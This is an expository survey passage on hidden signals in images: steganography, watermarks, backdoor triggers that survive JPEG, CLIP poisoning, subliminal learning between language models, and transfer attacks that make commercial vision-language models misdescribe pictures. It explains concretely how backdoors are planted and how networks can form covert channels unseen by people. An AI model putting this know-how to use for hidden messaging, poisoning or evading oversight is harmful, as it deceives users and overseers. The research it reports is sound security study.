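The long message is extremely fragile, because a change of one level anywhere alters a remainder. To make a bit survive, the sender has to spread it over many values, and the receiver has to add them up, much as a backdoored network does when it detects a faint pattern. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) analyses this kind of signal for watermarks, which are marks hidden in a picture to show where it came from. Each element of the signal is +ρ or −ρ, and the channel adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the receiver records only the sign of what arrives, each element can carry

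C = 1 − h(Φ(−ρ/σ)) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here Φ(−ρ/σ) is the probability that noise reverses the sign, and h measures the uncertainty this causes. The paper prints the formula without the "1 −", which would give a noiseless channel zero capacity. A signal twice as strong as the noise carries 0.84 bits per element, and one equal to the noise carries 0.37.

If the receiver treats the photograph itself as noise, with independent values that have a standard deviation of 50 levels, and the sender moves every value by one level, the formula gives less than 0.0002 bits per value, or about 28 bits for the whole picture. Changes of the same size carried 239,000 bits when the receiver could rely on exact values. Lampson's observation about noisy channels still holds, because the capacity is above zero. The sender also knows the photograph, and can send more than 28 bits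 by fitting the signal to it.

### Networks that hide and networks that read

Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, trained neural networks to hide one full-sized colour photograph inside another. *Decode and Transfer* (2019) describes the three parts of the system. A preparation network recodes the secret picture, a hiding network merges the result with the cover picture, and a revealing network recovers the secret. Baluja trained all three together to minimise

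‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖

where c is the cover, c′ the altered cover, s the secret and s′ the recovered secret. The first term keeps the cover looking normal, the second keeps the secret readable, and β sets the balance between them. Older methods often wrote a message into the last binary digits of the pixel values. Baluja's networks instead spread the secret across all the available bits, as *Multi-Image Steganography Using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

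*A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) puts the capacity of this method at 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for HUGO, a traditional method. The comparison is misleading, because 24 bits per pixel is the uncompressed size of the secret picture. For a 224 × 224 picture, that is 1.2 million bits, which would fill the whole file and leave no room for the cover, so the file can't store both pictures exactly. The method works because neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a photograph contains much less information than 24 bits per pixel, and because the recovered secret only has to look like the original.

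Exact messages need a different design. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to write a string of bits into a picture and a decoder to read it back. Between the two, a noise stage blurred, cropped or otherwise damaged the picture during training, so the encoder learned to write bits that survived. JPEG compression was hard to include because its rounding gives no useful gradient for training, so the researchers used substitutes that remove fine detail in a similar way. Methods for hiding whole pictures have mostly skipped this kind of training. *Exploiting Fine-Grained DCT Representations for Hiding Image-Level Messages within JPEG Images* (2023) reports that earlier methods assumed the picture would be sent in a lossless format, though JPEG is more common.

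### More bits or stronger bits

A long message with many errors may deliver less than a short, accurate one. *Video Seal* (2024) compares them by calculating an expected capacity. If the sender writes n bits and the receiver reads a share p of them correctly, the expected capacity is

n × (1 − h(p))

where h is the same function as before. Writing 64 bits with 90 per cent accuracy delivers about 34 bits, and writing 128 with 80 per cent accuracy delivers about 36. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the sender uses an ideal error-correcting code, so a real system delivers less.

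The table applies it to two systems. In tests for *DiffusionShield* (2023), HiDDeN's accuracy on small CIFAR-10 pictures fell to 77 per cent with a 128-bit message. *SpecGuard* (2025) describes a newer system that hides 128 bits with 99 per cent accuracy and a PSNR of 42.9 dB, or changes of about 1.8 levels. The figures for blurred and rotated pictures are based on the assumption that those tests also used 128 bits.

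| System and condition | Bits written | Bits read correctly | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN, CIFAR-10 pictures | 128 | 77% | 28 bits |
| SpecGuard, undamaged | 128 | 99% | 118 bits |
| SpecGuard, blurred | 128 | 98% | 110 bits |
| SpecGuard, rotated by 45° | 128 | 82% | 41 bits |
| SpecGuard, rotated by 90° | 128 | 65% | 8 bits |

*DiffusionShield* reports nearly 100 per cent accuracy for its own method at the same message length, with smaller changes to the image, so HiDDeN's result doesn't show a limit of small pictures. Rotating an image by a quarter turn loses no pixels but destroys most of the message, because the parts of the signal are no longer in the positions the decoder relies on.

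*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) attributes the lower robustness of longer messages to the space available for each bit. The method it studies divides the picture into a grid of blocks, one for each bit, so a longer message needs smaller blocks. Its 1,024-bit version uses blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which implies a picture 256 pixels wide. A 64-bit message would then have blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 16 times as many pixels to average. If the noise in different pixels is independent, a bit in the larger block stands out four times as clearly. Another version stores 4,096 bits in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels by giving each block one of 16 shades instead of one of two. These shades are closer together and presumably easier to confuse.

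*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, reports that longer messages tend to lower picture quality or raise the error rate. Some watermarks carry no message. Tree-Ring, the survey's example, shows only whether the mark is present.

### Outsiders who find or read the secret

A picture can look unaltered to people even when a program can easily tell that it hides another. Mallet and Bas (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, tested five systems that hide one picture in another. They made 2,500 altered pictures with each system and trained a conventional detector, which looks for unusual statistics in small groups of pixels, to separate them from ordinary pictures. The detector was right more than 99 per cent of the time for four systems and 80 per cent for Baluja's, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

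One of the four, HiNet, changes pictures very little, with a PSNR of about 46 dB in other tests, while Baluja's system changes them more, at about 37 dB. A smaller change is therefore not always harder for a program to detect. Mallet and Bas also built a much simpler detector, which summarises each picture in eight numbers and was right between 62 and 85 per cent of the time. Later designers claimed that their systems were hard to detect, but Baluja had not. Mallet and Bas quote his statement that "we do not attempt to conceal the existence of a hidden message", only its content.

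Even 99 per cent accuracy may be too low for screening a large website. If 100 pictures in a million hide something and the detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it finds 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 that hide nothing. Accuracy also depends on the training data. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors against 12 hiding methods. Detection was nearly perfect for methods and pictures like those in the training data but much worse for unfamiliar ones. A sender with a new method therefore has an advantage, at least until somebody collects examples of it.

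The hidden content may not be safe either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, trained HiNet in the usual way, kept only its decoder, and applied it to pictures made by ten other hiding systems. The decoder had not been trained on those systems' output, but it often recovered a rough picture of the secret, with traces of the cover still visible. To measure the leak, the researchers tested whether an image encoder could use each recovered picture to identify the original among thousands of images. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

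They also tried training the decoder on covers with stronger texture and secrets with weaker texture and, separately, adding a heavier penalty for changing the cover's broad shading. The table shows, for five of the ten systems, the share of secrets that the encoder identified on its first attempt.

| System that hid the picture | Ordinary decoder | Adjusted textures | Adjusted textures and heavier penalty |
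|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja's | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| StegFormer | 0.7% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| StegFlow | 3.4% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| EFCA-DIH | 31.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% |
| Ectformer | 64.6% | 74.5% | 27.8% |

The results varied. Baluja's system resisted all three decoders fairly well, but an eavesdropper could still try each decoder in turn and check the output. Liu and colleagues found that most of the systems put the secret into middle and high spatial frequencies, which probably explains why a decoder trained for one system can read secrets hidden by another. Networks trained separately for the same job seem to have learned similar hiding places, just as separately trained classifiers learn similar fragile patterns.

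These systems are vulnerable because they have no secret key. In cryptography, a method should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Mallet and Bas point out that anyone with HiNet's published weights can extract what it hides. Many modern watermarks have the same problem. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* describes an attacker who marks enough pictures with known messages, solves a set of linear equations for the decoder's last layer, and can then forge somebody else's mark. Encrypting the message before hiding it would protect its content but not conceal that a message exists.

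### What ordinary processing does to a trigger

JPEG is the usual format for photographs on the web. A JPEG program divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and splits each block into 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result. Suppose the step is 10 and a sender raises a pattern's strength from 40 to 43. The program rounds 4.3 to 4, and the change is lost. If the sender raises the strength to 46 instead, the program rounds 4.6 to 5, and the receiver gets 50. Programs use larger steps for fine patterns than for broad ones, because people notice the loss of fine detail less. JPEG therefore removes fine triggers first, although they are the easiest to hide from people.

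In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a trigger to survive this. To find a combination of wave patterns that made the attack succeed while changing the picture little, their program repeatedly picked three at random from the broadest 18 per cent of the spectrum and retrained a test classifier on pictures containing them. The researchers then poisoned 5 per cent of the training data and processed the triggered test pictures before classifying them. The table compares the trigger's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with those of a visible patch and the faint colour ripples that Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed in 2021.

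| Processing before classification | Visible patch | Fine colour ripples | Low-frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 97.9% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 92.6% | 8.6% | 75.9% |
| Slight blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 15.1% | 6.5% | 98.5% |
| Noise removal (BM3D, weaker setting) | 98.4% | 15.8% | 99.1% |

Most people would not notice compression at quality 90, yet it reduced the ripples' success rate to about chance. JPEG programs usually also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which may be part of the reason. In a control test, a version of the new attack that could search the whole spectrum succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time on unprocessed pictures and 9.5 per cent at quality 90. The trigger therefore survived because the search was restricted to broad patterns, not because of the search itself.

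The triggers that survived were still hard to see. Qiao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 44.3 dB for the low-frequency trigger and 41.2 dB for the ripples. Wang and colleagues had found that single broad ripples made poor triggers, so the choice of pattern and its strength must matter as well as its width. The processing also made the network with the low-frequency backdoor much worse at classifying clean pictures. Its accuracy fell from 92.9 to 82.7 per cent at quality 90, and to 72.2 per cent with the slight blur. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the same processing would remove less from a full-sized photograph.

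Broad patterns also survive resizing better than fine ones. A program that halves a picture's width and height typically averages each group of four pixels. A checkerboard that adds 8 levels to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next cancels out. A random pattern of the same strength shrinks to about 4 levels, while a stripe 50 pixels wide hardly changes.

Cropping damages a pattern differently, by moving it relative to the frame. If a crop removes one column from the left of a picture, the light and dark of the finest stripes swap places. Stripes that repeat every 56 pixels still line up almost perfectly. A random pattern shifted by one pixel has almost no resemblance to the original, so a receiver that looks for it in a fixed place would miss it. An attacker can prepare for this by repeating the trigger in all four corners, as in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, or by including random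 crops when computing the perturbations, as Geiping and colleagues did.

A photograph of a printed picture combines most of these changes with uneven light, a slanted viewpoint and camera noise. Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it note survived this, but anyone could see it. For *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2020) trained an encoder to hide nearly invisible messages and a decoder to read them, simulating all these distortions between the two. The decoder could read messages from photographs of prints and screens. The system hides 100 bits in a picture 400 pixels wide, which leaves 56 for the message after error correction. Changes of one level could hide about 760,000 bits in the same picture if nothing disturbed it.

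Training with simulated damage also helps on real websites. Sun and colleagues sent pictures with hidden messages through social media platforms. The messages survived on platforms that compressed the pictures lightly, but heavier compression often destroyed them. Simulating a platform's processing during training recovered part of what had been lost. A sender who knows how a website processes pictures can therefore prepare for it, but a defender who processes pictures to remove hidden messages can use unpredictable settings.

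### Receivers that learn to disregard the signal

A signal can reach the receiver intact and still have no effect, because of how the receiver was trained. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took faint triggers that work well on ordinary classifiers and planted them in encoders that learn from pictures without labels. They then trained a small classifier on top of each encoder. WaNet's warping trigger succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time on average and ISSBA's noise 11.0 per cent, both close to chance. A visible patch succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time.

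Contrastive training explains the failure, because it rewards the encoder F for ignoring certain changes to a picture, such as altered or missing colours. If the trigger T is one of those changes and the training has worked perfectly, F(T(x)) is the same as F(x), and the next classifier receives the same input for a picture of a dog with or without the trigger. A backdoor needs F(T(x)) to resemble the output for the target class instead, and the encoder can't meet both requirements.

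The proof doesn't directly cover WaNet's warp because the warp is not one of the usual alterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder also learns to disregard small changes that resemble the ones it was trained on. As evidence, they report that a classifier trained on a contrastive encoder's output performed poorly at separating warped pictures from ordinary altered copies.

They then designed a trigger to avoid this effect. They trained it to make the picture's colours differ from those of the usual altered copies, to move the encoder's output towards the target class, and to keep the picture close to the original. The new trigger succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time on average, with a PSNR of about 36 dB when the encoder had trained on CIFAR-10. This attacker has a lot of control, since they modify the encoder and know which alterations its original training used. An attacker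 who can only add poisoned pictures to the training data has a harder task. In the same paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, CTRL, an invisible attack of that kind, succeeded between 62 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the training method.

### Messages that nobody designed

All these channels have a deliberate sender, but networks can also develop a channel as a side effect of training. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system in which one network turns an aerial photograph into a street map, another rebuilds the photograph from the map, and a third checks whether the map looks real. Training penalises any difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

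The rebuilt photographs contained details that were not visible on the map, such as dark spots on a roof. The first network had learned to add a faint, high-frequency signal to the map, and the second had learned to read it. The researchers could make the second network produce a different photograph of their choice by slightly altering a map.

The training objective rewarded hidden messages, although nobody had asked for them. It has the same two parts as Baluja's, since the map has to look normal and the photograph has to be recoverable from it. Hiding the missing details in the map was an effective way to satisfy both. The same thing could happen wherever training requires one network to recover information from another network's output and that output is checked only for its appearance.

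*Radioactive Data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to mark pictures so that their owner can test, from a network's weights, whether it was trained on them. For each class, the owner picks a random direction u in the space of an encoder's outputs and perturbs that class's pictures so that their outputs move slightly along u. In a classifier trained on these pictures, the weights for that class tend to lean towards u as well. To test a suspect network, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between its weights for the class and u.

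In 512 dimensions, the cosine with a random direction typically has a size of about 1/√512, or 0.04, so a value of 0.2 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The owner can combine the evidence from many classes. On ImageNet, the test detected marked data with less than one chance in 10,000 of a false alarm, even when only 1 per cent of the training pictures carried the mark. It also worked across different network designs, after a calculation that matched up their outputs. The message is only one bit, whether the network trained on marked pictures, but it survives training.

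### Traits that pass between related models

In subliminal learning, a student model trains on a teacher model's output and picks up a trait that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known case, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a language model told to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second copy of the model trains on the lists and then names the owl as its favourite animal more often. Most of the evidence comes from text, and even the studies that involve pictures use numbers to transmit the trait.

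A short calculation shows why the two models need to share a starting point. Write t for the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and J for the rates at which the model's numerical output changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original's by about Jt. If a student with the original weights takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

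s = αJᵀJt, so that s · t = α‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

where α is the step size. The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about, unless the output shows no trace of the teacher's change. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, add that a sufficiently small step of this kind brings the student closer to the teacher overall. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and nothing guarantees that its step will help. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from another family.

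*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the trait travelled through meaningful associations. This is good evidence that arbitrary connections, which the teacher and student share, carry much of the signal. That would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

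The signal can include a conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words or digits, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. A backdoor can thus pass to a related model through data that contain neither the trigger nor the response, although this one passed only in part.

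Hatami and colleagues added pictures to the set-up. They trained a teacher model, which handles both pictures and text, to prefer one kind of animal, then showed it drawings of coloured shapes. The teacher had to count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. With three or four shapes, for instance, it could choose any numbers from 25 to 49. A control teacher with no preference did the same task. A separate student was trained on each teacher's answers, and both students saw the same drawings.

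When the students later chose among pictures of six animals, the first picked the preferred animal more often than the second, by up to about 10 percentage points. The size of the effect varied with the animal, the model and the way the teacher chose its numbers. Since the drawings were identical, the numbers must have carried the preference. Eight free choices from 25 values can hold about 37 bits per drawing, which is more than enough to encode the preference.

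In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 100,000 number sequences and no pictures. The sequences came from a teacher model instructed to love something, such as cats. After training, the students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of cats. Across the animals and colours tested, the average shift was 5.4 per cent of the distance between pictures of other things and pictures of the favoured animal or colour.

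The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a prompt such as "A spotted animal", the generator drew the student's animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Favoured colours and art styles hardly appeared more often. The teachers passed on mainly the topic, since students of a teacher that hated cats also made the generator draw more cats.

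The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues remains closer to a channel in pixels, because a new network learned about the classes from the perturbations themselves. That network could differ in design and starting weights from the one used to make the perturbations, because the patterns it learned also occur in real photographs. To test whether pixels can also carry an arbitrary trait, researchers could have a biased model generate or retouch ordinary pictures, then train two students on them, one with the same starting weights as the biased model and one with different weights.

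## Vision-language models and training data taken from the web

Most of the classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels and were trained on curated datasets. A vision-language model writes free text about an image, and its image encoder has often been trained on hundreds of millions of web images that nobody has checked individually. Both differences could help a sender, because a sentence can carry more information than a class label and anyone can put an image on the web.

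### From a picture to a sentence

A typical vision-language model starts with an image encoder, often CLIP's or a close relative. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model takes in the converted output along with the user's question q, and writes its answer one word at a time. For a picture x, the probability of an answer with the words s₁, s₂ and so on is

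P(s | x, q) = P(s₁ | x, q) × P(s₂ | s₁, x, q) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x, q) × …

The language model receives the encoder's output instead of the pixels. If a perturbation makes the encoder's output for a dog resemble its output for a train, the language model cannot correct the mistake and describes a train.

A smaller shift can also change the whole answer, because each word depends on the ones before it. Suppose that after "a photo of a" the model scores "dog" 1 point higher than "train", and no other word comes close. The model then gives "dog" a probability of 73 per cent. A perturbation that shifts the difference by 2 points in favour of "train" gives "train" the 73 per cent instead. Once the model has written "train", it is likely to go on to describe a station rather than a lawn.

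### Attacks on commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' weights, so an attacker has to design the perturbation on surrogates and rely on transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. Their method, M-Attack, needs a source picture x, a target picture t and three public versions of CLIP. At each of 300 steps, the program takes a random crop of each picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the crops to full size. It then changes the source's pixel values by about one level to increase

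the average over the three encoders of cos(fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(crop of t))

where fⱼ is the output of encoder j and cos is the cosine of the angle between two outputs.

The attack depends heavily on the cropping. When the researchers matched whole pictures instead, the surrogates placed the altered picture closest to the target, but the attack succeeded least often on the commercial models, apparently because it had fitted the surrogates too closely.

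To score the attack, the researchers had the same commercial model caption both the altered picture and the target, and a language model rated how similar the captions were on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted anything above 0.3 as a success. On 100 pictures, the success rates were:

| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
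| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

The 0.3 threshold is lenient. The researchers also labelled each target picture by hand with keywords such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". At 16/255, GPT-4o's caption matched all the target's keywords for only 13 per cent of pictures.

Zhao, Li and colleagues improved the method in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) and tested it on much newer models. They had found that two crops that shared most of their pixels could give almost unrelated gradients. The encoders cut pictures along a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes what falls into every patch. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. If each crop's gradient is a shared direction plus a random part with variance σ², and the random parts are unrelated, averaging cuts the variance to σ²/10 and leaves the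 shared direction intact. M-Attack-V2 also aims at two extra pictures similar to the target.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

These figures are rough. With 100 pairs of pictures, a rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and elsewhere in the paper the rate for GPT-6 Astra is 69 per cent under what seem to be the same settings. But the change since 2025 is too large to be noise. The original M-Attack's rate at 16/255 fell from 95 per cent on GPT-4o to 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, and rose from 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different language models to judge the captions, which may explain some of the change, but newer models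 are not always harder to fool.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) got similar results in a larger test, reported in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used 1,000 pairs and required a similarity above 0.5. At a budget of 16/255, their attack succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 50.8 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6. It also beat the earlier attacks at every budget they tried, by a wider margin at the larger budgets.

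Their method includes a filter on the gradient. The program splits the gradient into wave patterns and multiplies each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for an even tint to 1 for the finest pattern. A pattern halfway up the scale keeps about 35 per cent of its strength. The idea is that the finest parts of a gradient reflect quirks of the surrogate that other encoders don't share. The filter raised success on GPT-5.4 from 39.0 to 44.5 per cent but lowered it slightly on Gemini 3 Flash, so the explanation is plausible but not well established. The number of surrogates mattered far more. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, the attack succeeded only 6 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4.

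Extra reasoning hardly protects the models from these attacks. Yuan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 74.0 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched on, and 46.1 per cent on GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues report 98 per cent on OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images. It sometimes detected odd artefacts in a picture, but its final answer still followed the target. One would expect this if the damage happens in the encoder, before reasoning starts.

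### How far these results reach

The highest success rates come from changes that many people could probably see. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 changes pictures by about 11 levels on average (root-mean-square). This gives a PSNR of about 27 dB, below the 30 dB that Lin and colleagues required of their triggers. Zhao and colleagues report that, in a small study with people, the pictures looked comparable to M-Attack's and better than those from other attacks, but this comparison does not show that people miss the changes. The results at 8/255 and below are better evidence about hidden signals. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on the GPT-6 models 44 to 51 per cent of the time at 8/255 and at most 20 per cent at 4/255.

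Some models resist these attacks, and nobody has explained why. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a perturbation that made a small open model describe a military tank as an ambulance. Attacks on one such model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time at the larger budgets, but the success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed around 2 per cent at every budget. The source and target pictures were paired at random, so most attacks had to make the model describe a subject unrelated to the one pictured.

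An attacker who only needs the target model to give a wrong description, and doesn't need a particular one, can use a surrogate quite unlike the target. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), perturbations designed on ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, disrupted captions from six commercial models. A basic method succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest method succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time on xAI's Grok.

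Two other findings matter more for signalling. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal patterns, designed on CLIP encoders, that push captions and answers from large vision-language models towards text the attacker has chosen. The universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed could change a classifier's answer, but the sender could not choose the new one. The second finding is that perturbations can survive an ordinary upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows replies from GPT, Gemini and Claude models to pictures submitted through the standard browser interfaces. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and wrote about elephants when the picture showed a pizza. These examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

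A success rate for captions is also weak evidence of how many different messages a receiver could tell apart. A caption that mentions the right animal in the wrong setting may pass the 0.3 threshold, so the keyword column is a better guide for a sender who needs every detail to arrive.

### Faint noise and faint writing

A sender can also hide words in a picture by drawing them only slightly brighter than the background. Many vision-language models can read text in photographs, so a model may pick up words that a casual viewer misses. This method is covert, but the words mean the same thing to the model and to a person who notices them. The sender needs no surrogate model because the target model's makers intended it to read text.

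Raising the contrast usually distinguishes faint text from an adversarial perturbation. If a word is written across a plain sky in letters 3 levels brighter than the background, an editing program that multiplies the differences within the sky by 20 makes the letters stand out by 60 levels, and anyone can read them. The same change turns most adversarial perturbations into brightly coloured texture.

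Li and colleagues magnified several perturbations fivefold and found rough shapes in those from two older attacks. A person who sees such shapes might guess something about the target. But an inspector needs the original picture to isolate a perturbation this way, whereas faint letters on a plain background show up without it.

### Pictures and captions from the web

CLIP's training compares every picture in a batch with every caption in it. If uᵢ is the output for picture i and vᵢ the output for its caption, the loss for that picture is, leaving out a scaling constant,

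−ln [exp(uᵢ · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ)]

The loss falls as the model's output for a picture moves closer to its output for that picture's caption and further from its outputs for the other captions. The caption therefore serves as a label, and whoever publishes the picture usually writes it.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes the two usual poisoning attacks on CLIP. To change how CLIP classifies one particular picture, the attacker adds training pairs that match that picture with captions about something else. To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a trigger patch on random pictures and pairs them with captions for the target class. The attacker can write these captions from ready-made templates.

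In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in a CLIP model by poisoning 300 of 3 million image-caption pairs, or 0.01 per cent. Changing the model's answer for one chosen picture could take as few as three poisoned pairs. The backdoor's trigger was a small visible patch, so the result shows how easily CLIP learns from bad captions, not how well a trigger can be hidden.

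Getting pictures into the data is also cheap. Large web data sets are often lists of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and serve new pictures from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that 60 dollars would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. Checking each file against a published checksum would reveal the replacement, but it would also reject every picture that a website had merely resized or recompressed.

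These results are several years old, and companies rarely describe their filtering in detail, so they don't settle how exposed current training is. The 2025 paper on CLIP still treats injected image–caption pairs as a serious threat and proposes a new training method to counter it. Making a trigger invisible may matter less in web-scale data than in a small collection, because nobody inspects 400 million pictures by eye. It would mainly help the attacker when somebody examines a few of the training pictures, and later, when the trigger appears in a picture that people see.

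### A trigger that looks like camera noise

Researchers have since studied backdoors in models that write text. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) observe that most earlier attacks make the model insert a fixed sentence, which is easy to spot. They adapted a filter that detects words that don't fit the rest of an answer, and it cut the success rate of one such attack, TrojVLM, from 98.2 to 1.8 per cent.

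Their own attack makes the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. If q is the user's question and h the attacker's hidden one, the backdoored model f should satisfy

f(x + trigger, q) = f(x, h)

In Tran and Nguyen's main experiments, a model asked to describe a picture containing the trigger wrote an advertising slogan inspired by the scene, and a model asked a factual question named the most prominent colours. These answers depend on the picture, so they read naturally. Tran and Nguyen suggest a more dangerous version, in which a driving system asked for the closest object names the second-closest.

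The trigger is Gaussian noise, the fine random grain that cameras produce in poor light. The attacker is a model provider who controls all of training, so the attack does not come through web data. The provider first trains a teacher model to answer the hidden question when it is asked. A student model then learns to give those answers when the picture is noisy and the user asks something else. Besides copying the teacher's words, the student learns to match its probabilities for each word and the parts of the picture that its answer draws on. About 1,000 poisoned examples were enough, and 3,000 worked hardly any better.

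On BLIP, an open vision-language model, the attack succeeded 73.1 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 55.2 per cent on another. The rate for captions was only 13 to 20 per cent, but this score measures how closely the text matches a reference answer, so a suitable slogan can score low if it is worded differently. When scored only on whether it followed the hidden instruction, the model did so for every noisy picture and no clean one. On LLaVA, the question score was lower, at 43.1 per cent.

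The elaborate training adds less than one might expect. A simpler attack adapted from BadNets scored 72.7 per cent on the first set of questions, and a version of Phantasia that used a patch as its trigger scored 72.6 per cent. The model seems to learn the backdoor about equally well whether or not people would find the trigger suspicious.

Unlike a patch, noise could activate the attack by accident, because grain is common in photographs taken at night. Tran and Nguyen count this among the dangers of their attack, but for a sender it would be a nuisance. The false-alarm rate was at most 3.5 per cent on standard collections of photographs, but they report no test on naturally grainy ones. They also don't state how strong the added noise was, so its visibility can't be compared with that of other triggers.

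### Artists who alter their own pictures

Ordinary people also openly post images with faint perturbations to protect themselves. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) lists tougher CAPTCHAs, facial privacy and the prevention of unauthorised training among the uses of these perturbations. One research team made two such tools, Glaze and Nightshade, for artists who don't want image generators to learn from their work.

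Glaze is meant to stop a generator from imitating an artist's style. It alters a painting so that the generator's encoder gives it the features of another style, while people still see the original one. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator. *GLEAN* (2024) explains that Nightshade produces pictures whose captions look right to people but whose encoder features are far from what the caption describes. A picture captioned "dog" might have the features of a cat. This is clean-label poisoning, similar to the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, except that the attacker owns the picture.

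Independent tests have found that Glaze does not reliably protect artwork from imitators who take simple countermeasures. One countermeasure tested in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) is noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to the protected picture and then has a diffusion model enlarge and clean it. This removes the protective perturbation along with the noise. The Glaze team released version 2.0 after the researchers had finished a study with human judges. The researchers repeated some of their experiments and found that the new version changed the artwork more visibly but protected it no better against these countermeasures. According to *GLEAN*, the team responded to noisy upscaling and another cleaning method with version 2.1, which they say is more resistant, though that claim would need a separate test.

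Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't change a picture after publishing it, while an imitator can wait for a better cleaning method. Glaze may still deter people who don't bother to clean the pictures. These tests measured the imitation of style, so they don't show whether Nightshade works as intended. Testing that would require training a generator on data with a realistic share of poisoned pictures, after filtering the data as a developer would.

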